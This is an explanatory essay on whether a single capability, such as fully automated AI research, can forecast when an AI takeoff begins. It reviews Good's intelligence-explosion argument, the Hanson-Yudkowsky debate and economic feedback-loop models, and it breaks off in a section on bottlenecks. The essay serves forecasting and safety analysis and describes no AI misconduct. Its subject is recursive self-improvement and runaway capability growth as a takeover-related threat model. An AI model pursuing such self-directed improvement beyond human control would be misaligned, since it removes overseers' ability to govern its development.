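# Whether a gating capability can forecast the timing of AI takeoff

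## What a gating capability is, and what a forecast based on one must claim

A takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities grow much faster than their earlier trend. Most people who expect a takeoff expect AI to cause it. AI systems speed up the research and engineering that produce better AI systems (AI R&D), and those better systems speed it up again. Many forecasts of the date of takeoff rest on one enabling capability, called the gating capability or gate, which is usually the ability to do AI research without people. The forecaster estimates when AI will have that capability, then adds a delay, called the lag, to get a date for takeoff.

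The timing of a takeoff includes both when it starts and how long it lasts. A takeoff could start in 2027 and take fifteen years, or start in 2040 and take six months. It can also be fast without a sudden jump. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argue that a company whose AI can replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that if those AIs worked on AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The start may not have an exact date. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that makes better AI systems, has no exact moment when it begins, though it is still useful to speak of a point by which it has clearly begun.

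Whether growth has left its trend depends on the measure. The time horizon, maintained by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A capabilities index combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and the AI company Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

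These measures can easily mislead someone looking for the start of a takeoff. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, which is about twice the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Yet the same post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The kind of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 the 50% time horizon will reach years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks if the results are easy to check. A forecaster therefore has to specify which measure should depart from its trend, by how much, and for how long.

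### From Good's machine to automated research

The idea of a gate goes back at least to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

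Good defines his machine as better than people at everything, but his conclusion depends only on its skill at machine design, so later writers could treat a narrower skill as the gating capability. An earlier essay, Good (1962), had already singled out machine design. It suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

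Good gave no figure for the lag. He wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this requires each generation to be sufficiently better than the last and to arrive sufficiently soon. He estimated only the cost, saying that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also expected that until ultraintelligence arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership, and that their feats "by say 1980" would attract large grants for further development. In Good's account, then, progress could reinforce itself before any machine had the gating capability.

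Four decades later, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued over whether one capability could matter so much. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very abrupt takeoff) ran mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two met for a live debate in June 2011. Yudkowsky observed that, through nearly all of history, the process that made improvements was separate from the thing it improved. Natural selection builds a better amoeba, for example, but the amoeba does not then rebuild natural selection. A few innovations, such as sex and science, changed the improving process itself, and everything went faster afterwards. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code would remove the separation altogether, and that its growth would look completely different from what came before.

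Hanson, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (2008), tested this idea against history. If changes to the improving process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, he found that perhaps two were changes of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and none was at the level Yudkowsky ranked highest. In human history, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar magnitude. Hanson traced farming to accumulated innovations in managing plants and animals, and guessed that industry came from networks of specialists that only a large and dense enough economy could support. He concluded that the ability to change one's own workings need not bring the wisdom to change them usefully. Astral Codex Ten's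 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway.

Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor gauges of how fast a process innovates. For example, if wolves spend 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, there may eventually be fewer of them, because prey is limited. Hanson replied that he could not see where much confidence would come from without a link to the historical record or other data. Yudkowsky said this depended on how much he wanted the theory to predict. To put bounds on the doubling time of the next growth curve, he would need a much finer fit to the data than for a broad question, such as whether takeoff would be smooth.

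A handful of transitions cannot settle this, and Hanson acknowledged that the fossil record is poor. Even Yudkowsky, who believed in a decisive capability, did not claim the precision that a date requires. His later technical report restates Good's argument as a question about the growth rates that follow when intelligence is reinvested in making more intelligence, and ends by calling the subject an open problem.

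Forecasters now look for the gate in AI R&D, at different degrees of automation. Some choose automated coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its milestone the Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Others choose automated research, such as the same group's Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that milestone in 2027. The most demanding candidate is recursive self-improvement in a strict sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this is "not inevitable".

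### The three claims

A forecast based on any gating capability holds only if people can recognise when AI acquires the capability, takeoff does not happen without it, and takeoff follows it after a predictable lag.

Recognition fails if well-informed people still disagree, after the event, about whether AI has passed the gate. This has happened with broader milestones. In January 2026, Cotra's newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* discussed one such dispute. The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically amounted to artificial general intelligence, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"). Cotra and others disagreed, even with that definition to refer to. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle, seen with chess, in which someone proposes a test that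 seemingly only an intelligent entity could pass, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never measured intelligence.

Assessments of whether models have passed a gate inside AI research also differ, even though the companies can watch their own staff and models. Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models were yet producing two years of progress in one. METR, which had access to a private version of the company's risk report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

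The claim that takeoff requires the gating capability is false if growth rises far above trend and stays there while AI still lacks that capability. Any source of faster progress that does not depend on the capability is a parallel route, and Good's partnership of people and machines would be one. Anthropic may be a recent case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was running at about twice its earlier pace with human researchers still at work. Whether a doubling counts as takeoff depends on the forecaster's threshold. If parallel routes speed up progress enough, forecasts based on the gating capability will put takeoff too late.

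The lag claim fails in the opposite case, when AI passes the gate and the stated lag runs out but growth is still on its old trend. A forecast can be tested this way only if the forecaster gives the lag an upper limit, such as Cotra and Piper's "under a year". Mowshowitz writes that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would "quickly" end up with AI that can automate all white-collar work, but no observation could contradict that until someone attached a number to "quickly".

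In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion may not follow full automation if new ideas become harder to find or some other input limits the loop. They also distinguish between AI R&D being automatable and being automated, which a careless definition of the gate would merge. It is automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, but automated only when AI actually does the work. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing that work after AI is able to, so a company could have the capability for some time without any change in its pace of development. Lifland and colleagues attach a related condition to their forecast, that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

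"Predictable" is the hardest part to check. AI passes a given gate only once, so there will be only one lag to observe, and it will be known too late to help the forecaster. The forecaster has to estimate the lag from theory or from what happened after smaller gates. If people cannot agree on when AI passed the gate, the lag has no starting point, and the forecaster can always say that AI passed it later.

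### Adding the lag to the gate date

The arithmetic is a single sum:

takeoff date = gate date + lag

The gate date and the lag are both uncertain, and if they are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is 1.5 years for the gate date and 2 years for the lag. These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them. The variance of the takeoff date is then 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, and its standard deviation is √6.25 = 2.5 years.

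If the forecaster learns the gate date exactly, the lag is still uncertain, so the standard deviation falls by only a fifth, from 2.5 years to 2. If the errors are normally distributed, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true date narrows from about 4.1 years either side of the central estimate to about 3.3. Learning the lag exactly, with the gate date still uncertain, would reduce the standard deviation more, to 1.5 years.

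Independence is a convenient assumption that may well be false. If AI research is harder than people think, the gate will come late and the lag will probably be long too, which is a positive correlation. If a late gate means that companies have built far more computing capacity by the time AI passes it, the lag might be shorter, which is a negative correlation. The same two standard deviations give different results depending on the correlation.

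| Correlation between gate date and lag | Standard deviation of takeoff date, gate date unknown | Standard deviation of takeoff date, gate date known |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 0 | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| −0.5 | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |

Learning the gate date removes more than two fifths of the spread in the takeoff date if the gate date and the lag are positively correlated, but almost none of it if they are negatively correlated, because a later gate then tends to come with a shorter lag and the two nearly cancel out. The value of a good gate forecast therefore depends on a correlation that forecasters rarely state.

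Adding a median lag to a median gate date introduces a further error. Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Waiting times tend to have a long tail on the late side, so the median of their sum is usually later than the sum of their medians. For example, two independent waits, each with a mean of 2 years and a constant chance per month of ending, have medians of about 1.4 years each. Adding these gives 2.8 years, but the median of the total wait is about 3.4 years, some seven months later.

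All of this assumes that takeoff follows the gate. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that it never does, they can give a standard deviation for the takeoff date only for the cases in which takeoff happens.

### How far the definition moves the date

The forecast date for a gating capability depends on how the capability is defined. In a post on how much AI can do without people, Cotra argues that definitions matter more the closer one thinks the milestone is. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, she writes, a different definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. She defines AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary".

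Cotra describes three points on the way to show what a different percentage would mean. She starts with farming, where machines do much of the work but removing every person would still cut output by 100%, because tractors need people to run them. A field reaches adequacy when the loss from removing people first drops below 100%, so that machines can just barely keep going alone. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed things up, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Her 25% test is somewhat beyond parity.

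For AI research, she expected adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps another couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year. If "a couple" means two, the milestones are about two, four and five years away. She could therefore answer "two years" or "five years" when asked when AI will automate AI research, without changing her view of how AI will develop. This is the doubling or tripling she warned about. The forecast in the Redwood Research post, a little under 30% for full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, is also hard to compare with other forecasts without knowing how large a slowdown "full" allows.

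In Cotra's sequence, however, the choice of gate does not change the date of supremacy. Using parity instead of adequacy as the gate makes the gate later and shortens the lag from about three years to a year or less. The years taken off the lag, and much of their uncertainty, are added to the time before the gate. An earlier gate gives more notice, but it leaves a longer lag to forecast and may be harder to detect. Cotra says that she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, and that we will not easily be able to tell when it does, since no company would bother to hand its research over to AIs that could barely manage it.

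Takeoff needs to be defined as carefully as the gate. Mowshowitz lists several things that people mean when they give a timeline, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the moment when humans are functionally out of AI R&D, some effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These might be years apart. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, use "AI takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research. By that definition, the gate and the takeoff are the same event, so the lag is zero, and saying that one follows the other gives no information about how fast capabilities will grow.

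### Whose self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. He argues that an improvement loop works only if an automatic signal can stand in for human judgement about what counts as better, and that something has to generate that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Whether the system appears to improve itself depends on where one draws its boundary.

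The objection is stronger if we also count chips and money. A company whose AI wrote all its code would still need hardware to train on and investors or customers to pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues model such dependencies. They treat human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks, and include a feedback loop in which economic output finances more computing power. The "self" that improves could be the model, the company or the whole industry, and each choice would give a different date for when self-improvement began. If the gating capability is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, recognising when it has arrived is therefore a serious problem.

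A forecaster can avoid having to define the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" by measuring the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues, who note that writers have used the term inconsistently, instead define a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. People may still take part in the work, as long as hiring more of them doesn't drive the acceleration. Anthropic's own threshold is similar. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI's automation of R&D, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

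For detecting a speed-up, this reply seems largely right. The boundary matters again when someone has to divide the credit between the AI, the staff and the hardware, but that is an ordinary measurement problem that allows approximate answers. Salvaggio's other complaint is harder to answer. The benchmarks behind such measurements favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the pace of progress on them could double without doubling for the skills that further research requires. A measured speed-up is also an awkward gate because observers can recognise it only after progress has accelerated, when part of what the forecaster wanted to predict has already happened. How long the faster pace can last still depends on the people, chips and capital that the definition left out.

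## Theory of the feedback loop: when automated research speeds itself up

To judge whether faster research can sustain itself, growth economists have a standard method, which here means weighing the extra research that better AI does against the growing difficulty of finding improvements once the easy ones are gone. Whether a speed-up in AI research keeps building or dies away depends on which effect is stronger, and a short model can find the tipping point.

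### The core model

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let R be research effort. A simplified version of a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 links them in one equation:

growth rate of A = c · R · A^(−b)

The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent b describes how fast improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.5, a company needs 41% more research effort after each doubling of A to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. If b is 1, it needs twice the effort.

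Forecasters usually quote the inverse, r = 1/b, which they call the returns to research. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^b and integrating over time shows that A is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, so A doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire and equip researchers. With a fixed staff, growth in A slows for any b above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that this matches the record in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

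Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(1−b)

The growth rate now rises with A if b is below 1 (equivalently, if r is above 1). It stays constant if r equals 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−1) times as long as the previous one, so a forecaster who knows r and the length of the first doubling can calculate the rest. The table uses an illustrative six months for the first doubling after full automation.

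| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

An r below 1 does not rule out a takeoff. Suppose that A has been doubling every year and that full automation multiplies research effort tenfold overnight. A's growth rate also jumps tenfold. At r = 0.8 the rate then falls, returning to its old level after about five years, by which time A has grown 10,000-fold, compared with about 37-fold on the old trend. Most people would call that a takeoff, even though growth keeps accelerating after the jump only if r is above 1.

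In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect a large jump first. They argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They use r to answer the separate question of whether progress would accelerate further after that.

### Automating part of the research

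Companies will probably not go from no automation to full automation in a day. To allow for a mixture, let AI do a share f of the research while a fixed human staff L does the rest:

R = A^f · L^(1−f)

Substituting this into the first equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(f−b). It rises with A only if f is greater than b, or equivalently if

f · r > 1

At r = 1.2, growth starts to accelerate by itself once AI does about 83% of the research. At r = 2, the required share is 50%. At r = 0.8, it would be 125%, so no amount of automation is enough.

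If an AI system can do 60% of the research and r is 2, the loop is already past its threshold, and a forecaster waiting for full automation will miss the start of self-sustaining acceleration. If r is 1.2, the same system falls well short of the threshold, and if r is 0.8, its successors will too. Testing the system can't distinguish these cases, because r describes how hard the remaining improvements are to find. The threshold depends on the strength of the feedback, so whether a given capability is a gate depends on conditions outside the system.

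The formula for R assumes unit elasticity of substitution, which means that a fixed percentage gain in AI work can always offset a given percentage loss of human work. This assumption favors automation, because a fixed human staff then never caps progress, however much AI the company adds. Strictly, f is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%, and it equals AI's share of the work only under this assumption. If some human task, or computing power for experiments, is hard to replace, f will shrink as AI becomes plentiful.

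### Estimating r from the past

The same equation gives a way to measure r. If A has grown at a steady rate while ideas got harder to find, research effort R must have grown just fast enough to compensate, and r is the growth rate of A divided by that of R. For example, if efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson make this comparison using measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science for the growth of A, and the number of human researchers in the field for the growth of R. They conclude that software has likely been improving faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. In their model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, using existing chips.

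"Likely" can mean a wide range of probabilities. Forethought, which published their report, also published *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* This qualitative essay gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone can sustain accelerating progress, and higher odds for loops that run through chips.

Headcount is also a doubtful measure of research effort, because AI research depends on computing power as well as staff. If companies' computing power for experiments has grown faster than their staff, total effort has grown faster than headcount, and the true r is lower than a headcount-based estimate. Cunningham and colleagues count both staff at the leading AI companies, which has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has been growing about 3.3-fold. They round the growth in effort to threefold a year and compare it with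 an estimate that software efficiency also triples each year, which gives an r of 1.

That is the knife-edge case, in which a fully automated loop grows at a constant rate, but it is also a product of rounding. The companies keep secret how they split research spending between staff, experiments and AI's own work, so nobody outside them can weight the growth rates properly. AI's share of research effort may also be changing fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

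### Whether the loop is strong enough now

At today's level of automation the relevant quantity is f · r, and Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to calculate it. They split f into two steps, from software efficiency to capabilities and from capabilities to research effort. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, the ECI. On past data, one more point on the index is associated with about 15% more effective compute, so at r = 1 the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

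No one has measured how much one more point of capability currently raises productivity, so the paper estimates an average over a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, the feedback loop would have been running at a little under 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, and the paper concludes that feedback is "not currently strong enough."

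Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is below 9%, because staff probably overestimate their own gains and because human labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for engineers speeds up the whole effort less than fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The 15% threshold is less secure, because it depends on r and therefore on how fast software has been improving. The paper lists several estimates of that speed, some covering only pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) and others the whole process. The next table changes only the speed estimate.

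| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold drops to 7%, which is below the 9% drawn from Anthropic's staff. The survey's 2% to 4% stays below the threshold in every row. The negative finding therefore holds for most combinations of the published numbers, and it is strongest as a statement about the average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point on the index to add more to research than the last did, which would make the present loop stronger than that average. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

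A loop below its threshold can still make research faster. If f rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while r is 1, the pace rises with each step of automation and levels off when automation stops. METR found that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, which is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

### Accelerations that stall or stay narrow

A feedback loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI is good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at improving others. Suppose that training has two necessary stages, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Even if AI reduces the second stage's computing needs to zero, the total falls only by half. Growth can accelerate while the second stage still uses a lot of computing power, because improvements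 to it feed back strongly. The acceleration ends as the stage comes to use so little that further improvements hardly matter. Gains also shrink when a method is close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

AI is expected to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster on the same hardware. New model architectures take longer and need more resources to check. If growth accelerated during a spurt of easily checked improvements, an observer would have reason to announce a takeoff, but might have to retract that a year later.

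An acceleration in AI research may also fail to spread to other capabilities. In a variant of the model, Cunningham and colleagues separate skill at improving algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skill feeds back into research. It could accelerate while broad capabilities lag behind, for instance because good training data on messier work is scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though a narrow system might also discover something general, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Passing the threshold could therefore produce a takeoff on one measure of capability and ordinary progress on another.

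### A threshold with no fixed capability level

A model from outside economics arrives at the same condition. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes:

R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is how much of that gain survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. The term σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1, and shrink if it is below. In the core model's notation, χ · a is f and σ is b, so R_AI is f · r.

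Splitting f into a and χ shows how a company could cross the threshold without a better model. If a/σ is 1.6 and half of the potential gain gets through, the reproduction number is 0.8. If the company reorganises its review and testing so that 70% gets through, the number rises to 1.12. Conversely, a highly autonomous system contributes little if its work keeps failing evaluation. A company with many people in the loop can still have a high χ if they check and adopt the AI's results efficiently. Tests of the model alone would not detect these differences in how much of the potential gain gets through.

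In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, because it scales the gains and the growing difficulty equally. How fast progress is going is therefore only weak evidence about whether the loop has passed its threshold.

His model also includes the delay between making an improvement and having it in a finished successor. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement cannot grow at a rate above ln(R_AI) divided by this delay. With a six-month development cycle, the effect takes at least ten months to double if the reproduction number is 1.5, and at least three and a half years if it is 1.1. A company that passed the threshold only narrowly could see nothing unusual for years, even if it knew the date of the crossing. The lag depends on how quickly the reproduction number keeps rising, which cannot be inferred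 from that date.

The period above the threshold can also be short. Burtsev describes a research paradigm that limits capability, where σ grows without bound as capability nears the limit. If the gain stays finite, the reproduction number must fall below 1 before capability reaches the limit. A new paradigm can move the limit, so he does not present it as final. He also says his simulations are not forecasts.

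### Loops between companies and between industries

Burtsev extends the reproduction number from a single company or line of research to several companies that learn from one another. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1 and the pair is above the threshold. A forecaster who examined each company separately would conclude that neither was close to the threshold.

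*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to whole sectors of the economy. In its model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone. For example, if the software loop had 60% of the strength it needed, loops through other sectors could supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues, however, expect loops through the wider economy to be slower.

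Davidson and colleagues come closest in this literature to giving a theoretical lag. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

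The six-year figure is conditional because it is counted from an automation milestone whose date the model takes as given. The 5% means that even here the automation of software research has some help from elsewhere, which weakens the idea of a single gating capability. Trammell and Korinek reach a related view of the whole economy in their review of the macroeconomics of advanced AI. They find that automating production so fully that machines can build more machines would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research and development would speed up that transformation but "may not produce it in isolation".

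### How short the doublings can get

At r = 2, with a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling in the core model takes about eight days. The infinitely many doublings after it take less than three weeks in total. No one expects this to happen, so the useful question is at what point the equation stops describing anything real.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes the prediction of infinite growth in finite time to the use of continuous equations, in which every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to finish a better model before that model can help build another, so improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that A can become infinite by a finite date only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely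 many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains over those generations must add up to infinity. (Ord's r is the power of A in the formula for A's absolute rate of increase, so his values of r are not comparable with those above.)

In a 1985 toy model, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If any step has a minimum length, such as the time it takes to make a new chip or train a new model, the doubling times cannot keep halving and speed stays finite.

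Even if generation times have a floor, growth can still be faster than exponential as long as each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last, though it never reaches infinity. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation instead adds roughly the same percentage. Progress then starts at the exponential rate of human research and accelerates as automation cuts the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and later it levels off as the technology nears its limits. The length of the accelerating phase depends on how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

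Eth and Davidson accept that the time needed to train each new system and the limit that a fixed stock of chips puts on experiments will both slow progress. But they argue that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so automated research could keep shortening them. This is a good reason to expect generation times to fall for a while, but it does not show how far they can fall.

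Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort people or machines can use in parallel, and that raising this limit also takes research. In the usual models, by contrast, enough researchers working at once can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

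Growth after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of automated researchers, the standard model's result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later than the standard model implies. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

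Under this constraint, a historical estimate of r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an estimate above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell considers the usual evidence especially incomplete for forecasting timing. He allows that AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share all their logs. That could cause a large one-time jump in the ceiling, which would hide the constraint at first.

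### From a threshold to a date

The core model cannot predict dates on its own. The value of r sets the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings, while the length of the first doubling depends on c and on how much research effort automation adds. The starting date must come from outside the model. Even if someone knew that AI would do all AI research from 1 January 2028, and that the first doubling would take six months, the estimates of software progress listed by Cunningham and colleagues would allow an r anywhere from 0.83 to 2.1. Ten doublings would take ten years at the low end of that range and about nineteen months at the high end. A first doubling of three months would halve both figures.

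Better data on the past would narrow that range, but the past may be a poor guide to r after automation. Existing estimates come from a period when, each year, human staff doubled or tripled and the compute used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold. A software-only takeoff would combine a vast increase in research effort with nearly constant computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly at large scale. If so, part of what looks like progress in software depended on the growth in computing power, and r would be lower once that growth stopped. But researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power was growing, and would have found different ones if it had not been.

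Ord argues that returns over any finite period cannot show whether accelerating progress will reach a singularity, because the answer depends on what happens at capability levels that nobody has reached. He gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model this pattern leads to a singularity, but it also fits a curve that accelerates forever without reaching one.

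The choice of scale also makes takeoff harder to identify. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A forecaster who defines takeoff as faster-than-exponential growth can therefore find it on one scale but not on another in the same data.

Some of the missing quantities could be measured. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would be the current limit on parallel research, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise.

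## Theory of bottlenecks: what still limits progress once one kind of work is automated

The core feedback-loop model assumed that enough AI work can make up for a shortage of anything else that research needs. If that is wrong, one slow part can hold back all the others, and a company could automate most of its research without speeding it up much.

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

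overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a research team spends half its time coding, and AI makes the coding 12 times faster. Work that used to take an hour now takes 2.5 minutes of coding and 30 minutes of everything else, so the team works about 1.85 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 30 minutes would remain, so the team could work at most twice as fast. The numbers are only illustrative.

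A very large overall speed-up requires almost all of the work to get faster. A team can become 25 times faster overall only if at most 4% of its old workload stays at the old speed. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

The law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. But a team that codes 12 times faster might also write tools and checks it used to skip, and so get more out of each hour of its other work. How much that helps depends on how well plentiful coding can replace the scarcer kinds of work.

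### Substitutes and complements

The two inputs that matter most here are research labour, from people or AI, and computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

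The usual formula sets labour L and compute K to 1 at the start. With equal weights on the two, it is

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

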